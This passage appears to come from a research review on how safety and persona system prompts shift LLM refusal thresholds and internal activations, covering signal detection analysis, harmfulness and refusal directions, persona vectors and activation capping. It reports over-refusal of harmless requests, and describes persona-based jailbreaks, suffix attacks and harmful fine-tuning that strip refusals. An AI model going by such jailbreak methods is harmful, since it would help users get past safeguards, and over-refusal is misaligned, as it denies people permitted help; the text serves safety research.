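A refusal share of exactly 0 or 1 would make $z$ infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each refusal count and 1 to each total, so the share for $h$ refusals in $n$ replies becomes $(h + 0.5)/(n + 1)$.

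Without a prompt, for example, Vicuna refused in 1,941 of 2,000 replies to harmful questions and in 5 of 2,000 replies to harmless ones. After the correction, $H$ is 0.970 and $F$ is 0.0027, with $z$ values of 1.88 and −2.78, so $d' = 4.66$ and $c = 0.45$. With the Llama 2 prompt, refusals rose to 1,994 and 48, which gives $d' = 4.69$ and $c = -0.37$. The prompt lowered the threshold for refusing substantially and left discriminability almost unchanged, as the refusal hypothesis predicts.

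The table applies the same calculation to all eight models, using reply counts from Zheng and colleagues, who did not do this calculation themselves. Each cell shows the value without a prompt, then with the Llama 2 prompt.

| Model | Complied with harmful (of 2,000) | Refused harmless (of 2,000) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0 → 0 | 54 → 112 | 5.40 → 5.07 | −0.78 → −0.95 |
| CodeLlama | 7 → 1 | 23 → 105 | 4.94 → 4.79 | −0.20 → −0.78 |
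| Vicuna | 59 → 6 | 5 → 48 | 4.66 → 4.69 | 0.45 → −0.37 |
| Orca-2 | 330 → 2 | 0 → 20 | 4.45 → 5.34 | 1.25 → −0.35 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 1,047 → 47 | 0 → 9 | 3.42 → 4.58 | 1.77 → 0.31 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 207 → 0 | 0 → 5 | 4.74 → 6.26 | 1.11 → −0.35 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 959 → 15 | 0 → 2 | 3.53 → 5.44 | 1.71 → 0.30 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 380 → 3 | 0 → 1 | 4.36 → 6.10 | 1.30 → 0.13 |

The criterion falls in all eight models, so the prompt always made refusal more likely. But $d'$ also rises clearly in five of them, which we wouldn't expect if the prompt only raised the tendency to refuse. Treating the percentages of questions as rates gives a similar contrast, with $d'$ going from 2.97 to 2.98 in Vicuna and from 2.48 to 3.66 in Orca-2.

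Some of the rise in $d'$ may come from the correction. Without a prompt, none of the five models refused any harmless questions, and the correction turns zero refusals in 2,000 replies into a rate of about 250 per million. If Orca-2's true rate was about 6 per million, its $d'$ was already 5.34 and the prompt didn't change it. A sample of 2,000 replies is too small to distinguish those rates. The same explanation is harder to believe for OpenChat 3.5, which would need a true rate of about 1 in 30 million. The formulas also assume that the two curves are equally wide. If the evidence varies more among harmless requests than among harmful ones, lowering the threshold alone will look like a rise in $d'$.

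The scoring could also have contributed. Zheng and colleagues searched the replies to harmless questions for phrases such as "I cannot", but used a safety classifier to judge the replies to harmful ones and counted every safe reply as a refusal. Harmless advice in reply to a harmful question would therefore count as a correct refusal. If the prompt encouraged such replies, $d'$ would rise even if the model got no better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

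Neither hypothesis quite covers a third possibility. A safety prompt could give a model's recognition of harm more influence over whether it refuses, without improving that recognition. Suppose that a model encodes the harmfulness of a request as $m$, which is 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, and that the evidence for refusing is $a\,m$ plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Then $d' = 2a$. A prompt that raises $a$ from 1 to 1.5 raises $d'$ from 2 to 3 while $m$ stays the same.

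This explanation fits the models involved. The two with extensive safety training already refused nearly every harmful question, and their $d'$ fell slightly. Models with less safety training may have encoded the difference between harmful and harmless questions without having learned to act on it. The Llama 2 prompt gave them a rule against including harmful content in answers, and a model that follows this rule will refuse harmful questions far more often than harmless ones. Under the definitions used here, that is still an output-level change, even though the model's refusals distinguish better between harmful and harmless questions.

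### Thirteen models and 72 system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) ran the largest behavioural test of this question in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote 72 system prompts and tested them on 13 models. The prompts fell into eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Within a family, they ranged from vague ("Be safety-first when responding") to explicit rules with instructions for uncertain cases. Ten of the models were open-weight, with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, and three were closed frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

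For the signal detection analysis, the open-weight models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Many of the safe requests were designed to sound dangerous. The frontier models answered only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost. A smaller language model labelled the replies without seeing the request or the system prompt.

Gupta and Tanwisuth then asked how much of the variation in $d'$ and in $c$ they could attribute to the prompt family. They report partial eta squared, which is

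$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}},$$

where each $SS$ is a sum of squares, a measure of variation. It compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that remains unexplained. For prompt family it was .286 for the criterion and .080 for discriminability. Making the prompts more explicit also lowered the criterion ($\eta_p^2 = .188$) but had no significant effect on discriminability (.014). The choice of model mattered far more than either, at .914 for discriminability and .942 for the criterion.

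Prompts that tell a model to refuse gave the lowest average criterion (0.302), and prompts that tell it to answer gave the highest (0.553). All 13 models shifted in that direction. Discriminability was higher with the answering prompts (2.46) than with the evidence prompts (2.25) or the clarification prompts (2.28), but most other differences between prompt families were not significant, and their direction varied from model to model.

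The two effects differ less in practice than the eta values suggest. With $d'$ at about 2.37, moving the criterion from 0.553 to 0.302 raises correct refusals from roughly 74% to 81% and false refusals from 4% to 7%. With the criterion at its average, raising $d'$ from 2.25 to 2.46 raises correct refusals from about 75% to 79% and lowers false refusals from 6% to 5%. The effect on discriminability isn't negligible, but its partial eta squared is lower because the effect is less consistent.

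The overall pattern does not depend on the small frontier samples. With only the ten open-weight models, the values for prompt family were .360 for the criterion and .063 for discriminability. With all 13 models restricted to the same 28 requests, the values were .215 and .060. Only eight of those 28 requests were unsafe, so the study provides little evidence about any individual frontier model.

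The automated labels add some uncertainty. One human rater checked 105 replies from the frontier models and agreed with the label on 68.6% of them. The rater agreed on 18 of 21 refusals, but on only 5 of 27 replies that offered safe help in place of what the user had asked for. The signal detection analysis counts safe help and requests for clarification as failures to refuse, whereas Zheng and colleagues counted any safe reply to a harmful question as a refusal. This may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

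Their comparisons also differ. Gupta and Tanwisuth excluded the condition without a system prompt from their main statistical analysis, so their eta values measure differences between prompts. The large increases in $d'$ in the table above come from adding a prompt to a model that had none. It is quite possible that adding a safety rule improves a weakly trained model's discrimination, while the rule's exact wording mostly changes its threshold.

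Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that refusal-based $d'$ does not directly measure a model's ability to recognise harm. As shown above, $d'$ can rise without better recognition if the model makes more use of what it already recognises. A safety prompt could also make a model encode every request as more harmful, including requests for recipes. If the increase were the same for all requests, $d'$ would not change and $c$ would fall. From the counts, this would look like a change only in willingness to refuse, even though the model's representation of the requests had changed. Researchers have to look at the activations to rule this out.

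### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao and colleagues provide the best available way to look. They turned their finding that the last token of the request mostly reflects harmfulness, and the final marker mostly refusal, into two scores. For one request, the harmfulness score is

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Bigl[\cos\bigl(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}}\bigr) - \cos\bigl(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

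where $h_\ell$ is the activation at the last token of the request in layer $\ell$ and each $\mu_\ell$ is the average activation of known examples. A positive score means that the request looks more like the harmful examples. The refusal score has the same form but uses the final marker and compares refused with accepted requests.

The scores can diverge. Llama 3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about trading. Harmless requests that Llama 2 refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores, and many harmful requests that it answered had positive ones. So a false refusal does not necessarily mean that the model mistook a harmless request for a harmful one. This may explain the extra false refusals that safety prompts caused in Llama 2, but Zhao and colleagues did not test safety prompts, so their data can't show whether those refusals follow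 the same pattern.

The researchers did test other ways of changing refusal. Jailbreaks that add a string of nonsense to a request, or wrap it in a template (sometimes one that assigns the model a persona), generally lowered the refusal score, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harmfulness score negative as well. When the researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to comply with new ones, but their harmfulness scores hardly moved. Inputs and training can therefore change refusal without much changing how a model encodes harm. Safety prompts could plausibly do the same in the opposite direction, but this can't be assumed, because persuasive rewording sometimes changed the harmfulness score too.

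Zhao and colleagues steered a model while asking it whether a request could cause harm, and the results give these scores some causal support. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly." Subtracting it from harmful requests made the model answer that they could not cause harm, but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The researchers added the two vectors to different tokens, which might explain part of the difference in the answers. They added the harmfulness vector only to tokens before the question about harm, but added the refusal vector to all the input tokens because it had almost no effect when added only to the request. However, that weak effect also suggests that refusal is determined later in the input.

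Zheng and colleagues measured the final token, so the groups in their plots may reflect a coming refusal rather than harmfulness, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Without a safety prompt, the older Mistral model refused harmful questions only about half the time and never refused harmless ones. The two kinds of question were still largely separable, so their separation can't have depended on a firm decision to refuse, but the difference in the model's tendency to refuse could have been enough to separate them.

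If a safety prompt made a model more sensitive to one kind of harm, a harmfulness score based on a single general direction could miss the change. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hateful, harassing and violent requests had an average cosine of only 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction made the model deny, for every such request, that it could cause harm. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning had this effect on only 32% of the requests, and subtracting an average over all categories had it on 52%.

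### The nearest test inside a model

None of the four papers discussed in this section measures how a safety prompt changes both harmfulness and refusal in the middle layers. The closest, *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026), studies a rather different instruction, for responding to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Refusing to engage can harm these people, so an effective prompt should reduce refusals. The clinicians on the team therefore wrote a protocol that tells the model to acknowledge distress, check immediate safety and help the person find support.

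As a rough test of recognition, one condition in the experiment gave models a label describing the suicidal content of the post but no guidance on how to respond. The label did not reliably lead to good replies. On posts from Reddit, it reduced the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B refused or deflected from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of the model's replies with at least one fault, such as inaccurate information, rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. The clinicians' protocol, by contrast, reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons across models and datasets.

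For the internal test, Goel and colleagues computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, with no examples about suicide or self-harm. The protocol lowered the projection on this direction at the layers where they intervened, by roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations in Phi-4-mini and 0.9 to 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. They then measured the average shift at one layer of each model. They subtracted it from runs without the protocol to test whether the shift is enough to reduce refusal, and added it back to runs with the protocol to test whether the reduction depends on it.

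Both tests succeeded in Phi-4-mini. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many that the model had refused, subtracting the shift reduced refusals from 35.3% to 15.2%. Adding it back under the protocol raised them from 1.7% to 10.5%, and random shifts of the same size did not have these effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting the shift reduced refusals from 34.0% to 14.9%, but random shifts reduced them about as much, and adding the shift back left refusals at 0.5%. The refusal direction therefore accounts for part of the prompt's effect in Phi-4-mini, but there is no good evidence that it does so in Llama 3.1 8B.

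Goel and colleagues did not measure a harmfulness direction, so their results don't show whether the protocol also changed how the models encoded the posts. They do show that it changed more than refusal. In Phi-4-mini, an automated judge found faults in 44.7% of replies without the protocol and 2.9% with it. Adding the refusal shift back restored many refusals but raised the share of faulty replies only to 3.7%, so almost all of the improvement came from changes outside the refusal direction.

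## Do persona prompts move activations along trait directions that predict behaviour?

A persona prompt should change many things about a reply at once, including its tone, its opinions and what the speaker claims to have done. To track these changes inside a model, researchers compute directions for single traits, such as empathy or sycophancy, and for whole roles. Persona prompts reliably move activations along these directions, but the way researchers build the directions guarantees some of this movement, which makes it less informative.

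### How researchers extract a trait vector

The usual method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), and later studies follow it closely. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used it in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, so that people designing a chatbot could preview the personality their system prompt would give it. They extracted the vector for empathy in five steps:

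1. A language model wrote five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asked for compassion and close listening, and the other for detachment.
2. The same model wrote 40 questions that give empathy a chance to show, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
3. Llama answered every question under every prompt, which produced 400 answers.
4. Another model, acting as judge, rated the empathy of each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers kept answers to the compassionate prompts that scored above 50 and answers to the detached prompts that scored below 50.
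5. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of an answer, then over all the kept answers in each group, and subtracted the detached average from the compassionate one.

This is the difference in means described earlier, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues used 20 questions per trait, which gave 200 answers.

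The judge's filter matters because models don't always follow the prompt. Without it, polite refusals from a model told to be cruel would enter the average for cruelty. The filtered vector depends on what the model wrote as well as on what the prompt asked for, but it describes only cases in which the prompt worked. Karny and colleagues suspect that frequent refusals left them with fewer good examples for safety-related traits.

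### What the subtraction guarantees

Suppose a researcher builds a vector this way and then reports that the compassionate prompts raise the projection on it. If $\bar{h}_+$ and $\bar{h}_-$ are the average activations of the two groups of kept answers, the gap between the groups' average projections is

$$\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-} = \frac{(\bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} = \frac{v \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} = \lVert v \rVert ,$$

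which is positive whenever the two averages differ at all. Two finite sets of answers always differ a little by chance, so the compassionate prompts would appear to work even if they had no effect on the model.

Testing a vector on new questions guards against chance, because random differences in one set of answers won't recur in another, but systematic differences unrelated to the trait, such as answer length, can remain. A convincing test therefore needs to change part of the original method, for example by using a different kind of task, a measure of behaviour that doesn't depend on the same judge, or a vector built without persona prompts.

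In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a vector for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B from 50 moral dilemmas about things like charity and helping coworkers, then had the model play six economic games. In each game, they sampled 50 answers under each of eleven conditions: five instructions that encouraged altruism, five that encouraged self-interest, and no instruction. The altruistic instructions raised both the judge's ratings and the projections onto the vector. The selfish instructions left both at about the same level as no instruction.

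The second result is interesting because the recipe doesn't guarantee it. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may already be self-interested by default in these games, or that selfishness may not be the opposite end of the altruism direction. If the second explanation is right, a low projection means only that altruism is absent. Sun and Zhang also acknowledge a weakness in the method. GPT-4.1-mini rated both the answers used to build the vector and the answers in the games, so any bias it has would make the vector and the game ratings agree.

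### From traits to roles

Lu and colleagues used nearly the same method for whole characters. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on the 275 roles mentioned earlier, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. A judge sorted the answers by whether the model fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The researchers averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately, so one role could produce two vectors, and they dropped any group with fewer than ten answers. This left 377 to 463 vectors per model.

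In a principal component analysis of these vectors, 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance. That is few for vectors with thousands of entries, but averaging over so many answers removes most of the variation within each role. In individual answers from a set of ordinary chats, the components of this persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. The rest probably comes from differences in subject matter and grammar.

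The first component looked much the same in all three models. Roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan lay at one end, and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lay at the other. The roles' positions along this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Gemma's third component had little in common with those of the other two models.

Lu and colleagues also located the default Assistant on these components, using answers that the models gave with no system prompt or with one that told them to behave normally. On the first component, the Assistant lay 0.03 of the way in from the edge of the range that the roles covered. On the next nine, it lay between 0.27 and 0.50 of the way in, where 0.50 is the middle. The researchers had computed the components from the roles alone, so the method didn't force the Assistant to an edge. The Assistant Axis, by contrast, has the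 Assistant at one end by definition, because it runs from the average role to the Assistant. The first component and the axis have a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. This overlap is the best reason to think the axis reflects a real feature of how these models represent roles.

Some of this structure seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues had the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no chat training, read answers that the chat version had written in character, and obtained almost identical components. This shows that the base model already distinguishes these voices in much the same way when it reads them, but not that it could play the characters itself.

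A steering experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers used the axis from chat models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". With steering towards the Assistant, more completions described the speaker as a therapist or consultant, and fewer gave the speaker a religious purpose. Completions about the speaker's personality more often mentioned traits such as friendliness. This fits the character view's claim that the Assistant draws on kinds of people the model learned about in pre-training.

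### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

To test whether the axis predicts behaviour, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions and recorded the projection of each first answer onto the axis. They then continued every conversation with each of 440 harmful questions, such as one about running a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the Assistant along the axis, the more often the second answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers.

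This counts as a prediction because the first question was unrelated to the second. But the role prompt was still in the context when the model answered the harmful question, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful answer without the projection affecting the answer. The 2,750 conversation openings also came from only 275 roles, so they provide less evidence than 2,750 independent openings would.

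The projection onto the Assistant Axis measures how far a prompt has moved the model from its default, but identifying the character requires other directions as well. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant on this axis, yet the demon gives harmful answers more often. As a simplified example, suppose there are two dimensions, where the first coordinate is the position on the Assistant Axis and the second separates kind characters from cruel ones. The angel might be at $(-3, 2)$ and the demon at $(-3, -2)$, so the first coordinate alone could not distinguish them.

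An answer's position near the Assistant's end of the axis is fairly good evidence that the next answer will be harmless, but a position far from that end is much weaker evidence of harm. Answers near the Assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, while answers far from it were followed by both harmful and harmless ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

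### Steering and capping

Lu and colleagues also steered the chat models along the axis. Their first experiment used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. The models usually accept such roles while still calling themselves AI systems, but steering away from the Assistant made them stop identifying as AI. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steered away from the Assistant, Qwen mostly invented human lives, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, and Llama did both. Very strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

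The second experiment used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone likely to help with a harmful request. These succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the same kinds of question without a persona produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers considerably. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For instance, when asked how to disrupt businesses, a model playing an "eco-extremist" proposed boycotts instead of vandalism.

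Constant steering pushes every activation, including those that were normal to begin with. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which sets a lower limit $\tau$ on the projection:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0),$$

where $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one. If $\tau$ is 5 and an activation has a projection of 2, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds $3v$ to bring the projection up to 5. An activation with a projection of 7 stays as it was. The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-play data, which is close to the Assistant's own average. They applied the cap to eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama, all in the later half of the model.

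Capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% and did not noticeably lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The true reduction may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and limits and seem to have chosen the best one using the same tests.

If a persona makes a model answer harmfully 65% to 88% of the time, a 60% reduction still leaves a rate of about 26% to 35%, many times the rate without a persona. This harm remained even though no activation in the capped layers could lie further from the Assistant than its usual level, so a good part of the jailbreaks' effect must come from changes along other directions or in other layers.

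Capping also seems to affect harmfulness more than role-play. In one conversation, the prompt assigned Qwen the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading. With the cap, Qwen would still take on the role, but it offered lawful alternatives or refused. This suggests that the Assistant Axis combines at least the model's usual identity and its usual harmlessness, which persona prompts can change separately.

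Trait vectors can also produce behaviour without a persona prompt. When Sun and Zhang added the altruism vector in the Dictator Game, where the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player, the average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. Subtracting the vector had weak effects, and subtracting large amounts made the model slightly more generous again. This is a further reason to doubt that the model represents selfishness simply as the opposite direction to altruism.

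Sun and Zhang tested a forgiveness vector in the Trust Game, in which the model sends money to another player, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. In their version, the other player had already betrayed the model. As they added more of the vector, the judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It described sums of around $30 as a careful way to rebuild trust. Without steering, it had tended to express sympathy for the other player and emphasise what it might gain from investing.

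The vector came from answers that a judge had rated as forgiving, so it may have captured what forgiveness sounds like. For traits such as altruism, where the model also has to make a choice, researchers can compare what it says with what it chooses. Many studies of traits such as empathy or humour have only the model's words and a judge's rating of them, so a similar mismatch between words and behaviour could go unnoticed.

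These experiments count against a strict version of the conditioning view, in which no vector can replace a prompt, because a vector can reproduce one trait, at least roughly. The experiments are consistent with Xu's finding that a vector can't replace a whole persona text, since a persona consists of many traits and usually some facts.

### Does the vector encode a trait or its vocabulary?

A trait vector averages activations over the tokens of answers, and each activation depends heavily on the word at that token. Altruistic and selfish answers use different words. In Sun and Zhang's Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer under steering towards selfishness and 0.02 times under equally strong steering towards altruism. A vector computed from such answers might encode vocabulary, and a persona prompt would then raise the projection simply by changing the words. Lu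 and colleagues found nearly the same components in a base model that only processed the text, which makes this worry more serious.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, addressed this problem by finding their directions without persona prompts. For each of the Big Five personality traits, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to everyday situations. Each pair contained two reactions to the same situation, one typical of someone high in the trait and the other of someone low in it. They ran these reactions through an 8-billion-parameter model related to Llama.

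Zhang and colleagues analysed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. They looked for features that were active for many more high-trait reactions than low-trait ones, or the reverse. They then rewrote all the reactions with different vocabulary and sentence structure and counted again how many activated these features. The table shows how many of the 500 high-trait and 500 low-trait reactions activated the chosen feature for each trait.

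| Trait | Original wording (high / low) | New wording (high / low) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 224 / 64 | 157 → 160 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 349 / 20 | 316 → 329 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 446 / 148 | 319 → 298 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 252 / 101 | 274 → 151 |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 208 / 113 | 132 → 95 |

Zhang and colleagues take the results as evidence that the features capture meaning, which seems right for the first three traits. But the neuroticism feature lost 45% of its difference and the openness feature lost 28%, so wording probably accounts for a fair part of what those two detect. Even the better features are far from complete, as the agreeableness feature did not activate for more than half of the agreeable reactions.

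Steering along these features moved the model's answers towards either end of the trait. The researchers had selected the features partly for this ability, but steering also worked in a separate set of situations in which the model gave someone advice. Because the features came from text without persona prompts, the circularity described above doesn't apply to them. The experiment shows that the model has trait features that can change its behaviour, but a persona prompt might produce the same behaviour in some other way. To find out, researchers could check whether persona prompts activate the features that survive rewording.

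*Many Are My Names* uses real persona prompts and controls for their wording. The researchers gave Gemma-3-4B four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy) and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish these personas from the Assistant and from characters in stories. For features at the markers between the user's message and the reply, they changed "You are" in the prompt to "You're" or "Respond as" and discarded any feature that no longer fired reliably. Together with other filters, this reduced the candidates in the middle layer of the three they studied from 31,357 to 225.

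Some of the surviving features belong to the core that the personas share with the Assistant. One, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, fired in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona, including the dog. Another, which makes the model describe itself as artificial, fired in between 47% and 98.9% of samples, depending on the persona. Adding either feature changed how the personas behaved.

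The control is limited because rewording "You are a dog" as "Respond as a dog" keeps the word "dog", so a feature for dogs may be active only because the prompt mentions one. Features for general traits of the Assistant, such as comforting people, are harder to explain this way because "You are a dog" doesn't mention those traits.

### Readings taken before the answer

An activation recorded before the reply begins cannot reflect the words of the reply. If its projection onto a trait direction predicted how the model would answer, the vocabulary objection would be much weaker, and a developer could check a prompt without generating any text.

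Karny and colleagues measured their projections at the last token of the system prompt. To test the projections, the team had a language model write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each of five requested strengths. The projections rose roughly in line with the requested strength. A linear fit explained 73% to 90% of the variance for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination.

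These numbers measure how well the activations reflect the prompt's instructions, not how the model will behave. A prompt instructing the model to be very toxic could score high for toxicity even if the model then refused. The same prompts were also used to choose the best layer, which tends to make the fit look better than it is. Shorter prompts gave larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and the method needed complete, punctuated sentences to give stable results.

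*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) reports that activations averaged over the answer give a stronger signal than activations from the prompt. The words of the answer may themselves add to the signal, so this result doesn't show that answer averages measure a trait better.

Ma and colleagues use the projection to rate a model's normal personality. They measure how far its activations lie along the line from trait-avoiding to trait-promoting answers, then assume that its behaviour lies equally far along. If the two extremes score 20 and 90 and the activations lie 40% of the way between them, the model scores $20 + 0.4 \times 70 = 48$. This score changes less than questionnaire results do when the wording changes. But they never have a judge rate the model's neutral answers, so they assume the link between projection and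 behaviour instead of testing it. That assumption may be wrong, because the logistic curve described earlier shows that behaviour can change abruptly as an activation moves steadily along a direction.

*Many Are My Names* provides some evidence that a signal present before the reply affects it. One feature, active mainly at a newline just before the reply, fired at least once in 90.8% to 100% of persona samples, compared with 7.7% of Assistant samples. A related feature stays active while the character speaks. Suppressing either feature made the model sound like an assistant describing a character, and suppressing both had the strongest effect.

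To measure this shift without relying on the text, the researchers used a separate set of prompts to compute a direction from the Assistant to the personas. Steering the features in an early layer moved later activations along that direction by more than the added vector's overlap with it could explain, so the later layers were responding to the features.

The related feature was also active in a few samples where nobody had asked for a persona, usually when the user expressed strong emotion. It was active in 23% of the Assistant samples in which users were stressed and 16.2% of those in which they were angry. The projection on the Assistant Axis also falls during long emotional conversations. Some of the replies in which the feature was active contained stage directions or theatrical language, which suggests that it follows the model's behaviour and not just the presence of a persona prompt.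 However, the researchers judged these replies by reading examples and did not measure how often the feature predicted them.

### Which layers and attention heads carry personas

Studies differ on the layers at which personas become distinct, partly because they measure different things. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on statements that matched or did not match 14 personas, including personality traits, ethical theories and political views. They recorded activations at the last token of each statement in all 32 layers and found large differences between matching and non-matching statements only in the final third of the layers. In Llama 3, the separation was clearest in the last layer.

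Their clearest measure is the distance between the centres of the two groups. For the five personality traits, it rose from about 0.4 near the bottom of Llama 3 to about 27 at the top. Activations usually get longer from layer to layer, as each layer adds to the residual stream, so some of this increase would occur for any two groups. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, corrects for scale by comparing each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It rose less sharply, from between 0.50 and 0.64 in the second layer to about 0.8 in the last. Very little processing has happened by the second layer, so the score there probably reflects differences in wording.

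Cintas and colleagues also found that personas share much of their representation. For five ethical theories, 719 of the 4,096 entries in Llama 3's last-layer activations helped to identify all five, and no more than 57 were unique to any one. Political views had more unique entries. The models were reading statements, not adopting personas, so these results show where a model distinguishes what different people would say rather than where a persona prompt takes effect.

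Experiments that alter activations got their best results at somewhat earlier layers. Sun and Zhang got their most stable effects at layer 20 of 28, and capping the Assistant Axis worked best between about 70% and 90% of the way up the model. In Gemma-3-4B, the features that distinguish one persona from another were rare at layer 9 of 34 and common by layer 17. The top layers may separate personas best simply because they mostly reflect the next word.

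Izawa and colleagues traced personas to particular attention heads. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own vector to the residual stream. The researchers computed trait vectors at many points inside Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness. In the residual stream, each vector's direction changed gradually through the early layers, then abruptly at one attention layer (usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and stayed nearly constant after that.

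To find which heads caused the jump, they scored each head by the dot product of its contribution with the trait vector for the whole attention layer. In each model, the same three heads scored far above the rest for all six traits. Adding the trait vector at those heads alone produced the trait under a neutral prompt.

They also ran the reverse test, which bears more directly on persona prompts. They prompted Qwen to show a trait and set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in layers 15 and 19 as well. The trait largely disappeared from the answers, while their coherence and the model's general knowledge stayed about the same. Removing random heads did not have this effect. In Qwen, persona prompts therefore influence these traits mostly through a small set of heads.

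Izawa and colleagues call these components "style modulation heads". The name fits the role-play view, in which a persona changes how the model writes but leaves most of its knowledge alone. The heads can't represent a particular character by themselves, since the same ones serve both humour and evil. Harmful traits may involve more than style, however. Amplifying harmful traits through the heads sometimes hurt general knowledge and instruction following more than ordinary steering did, and the researchers infer that harmful answers depend partly on the same circuits as those abilities. The pattern is also more spread out in larger models, with similar heads appearing in several layers of Gemma-3-12B and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.

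The heads might reread the prompt's description for every word, or they might read something the model computed from the prompt once and stored at later tokens. Izawa and colleagues silenced the heads at both the prompt and reply tokens, so their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

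## Is the change a lasting state or renewed from the prompt at every token?

A transformer carries nothing from word to word except the text and the key-value cache, so a persona prompt can reach the two-hundredth word of a reply by three routes:

- **Direct reading.** Attention reads the keys and values of the persona description itself.
- **Relay.** Attention reads the keys and values of later tokens, such as the user's question or the start of the reply, which hold something the model computed from the description.
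- **Wording.** The model infers the persona from the words of the reply so far.

A persistent change, as defined earlier, can't depend on reading the prompt directly. A stored character state would also have to carry more information than the prompt's wording does, so it would have to use the relay.

### How a one-word persona reaches the answer

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced a persona's effect over a short span, from one word in the system prompt to a one-letter answer. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small chat model. The system prompt gave the model one of 16 identities, such as a good student, a dull student or an Asian student, and the model then answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt ended with "The best answer is", so the next token was the answer.

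The persona seldom mattered. The model got 272 questions right as a good student but wrong as a bad one, and 245 the other way round. To find out what made the difference, Poonia and Jain took the 272 questions, ran the model as the bad student and copied in the output of one component from the good-student run. They measured the result as

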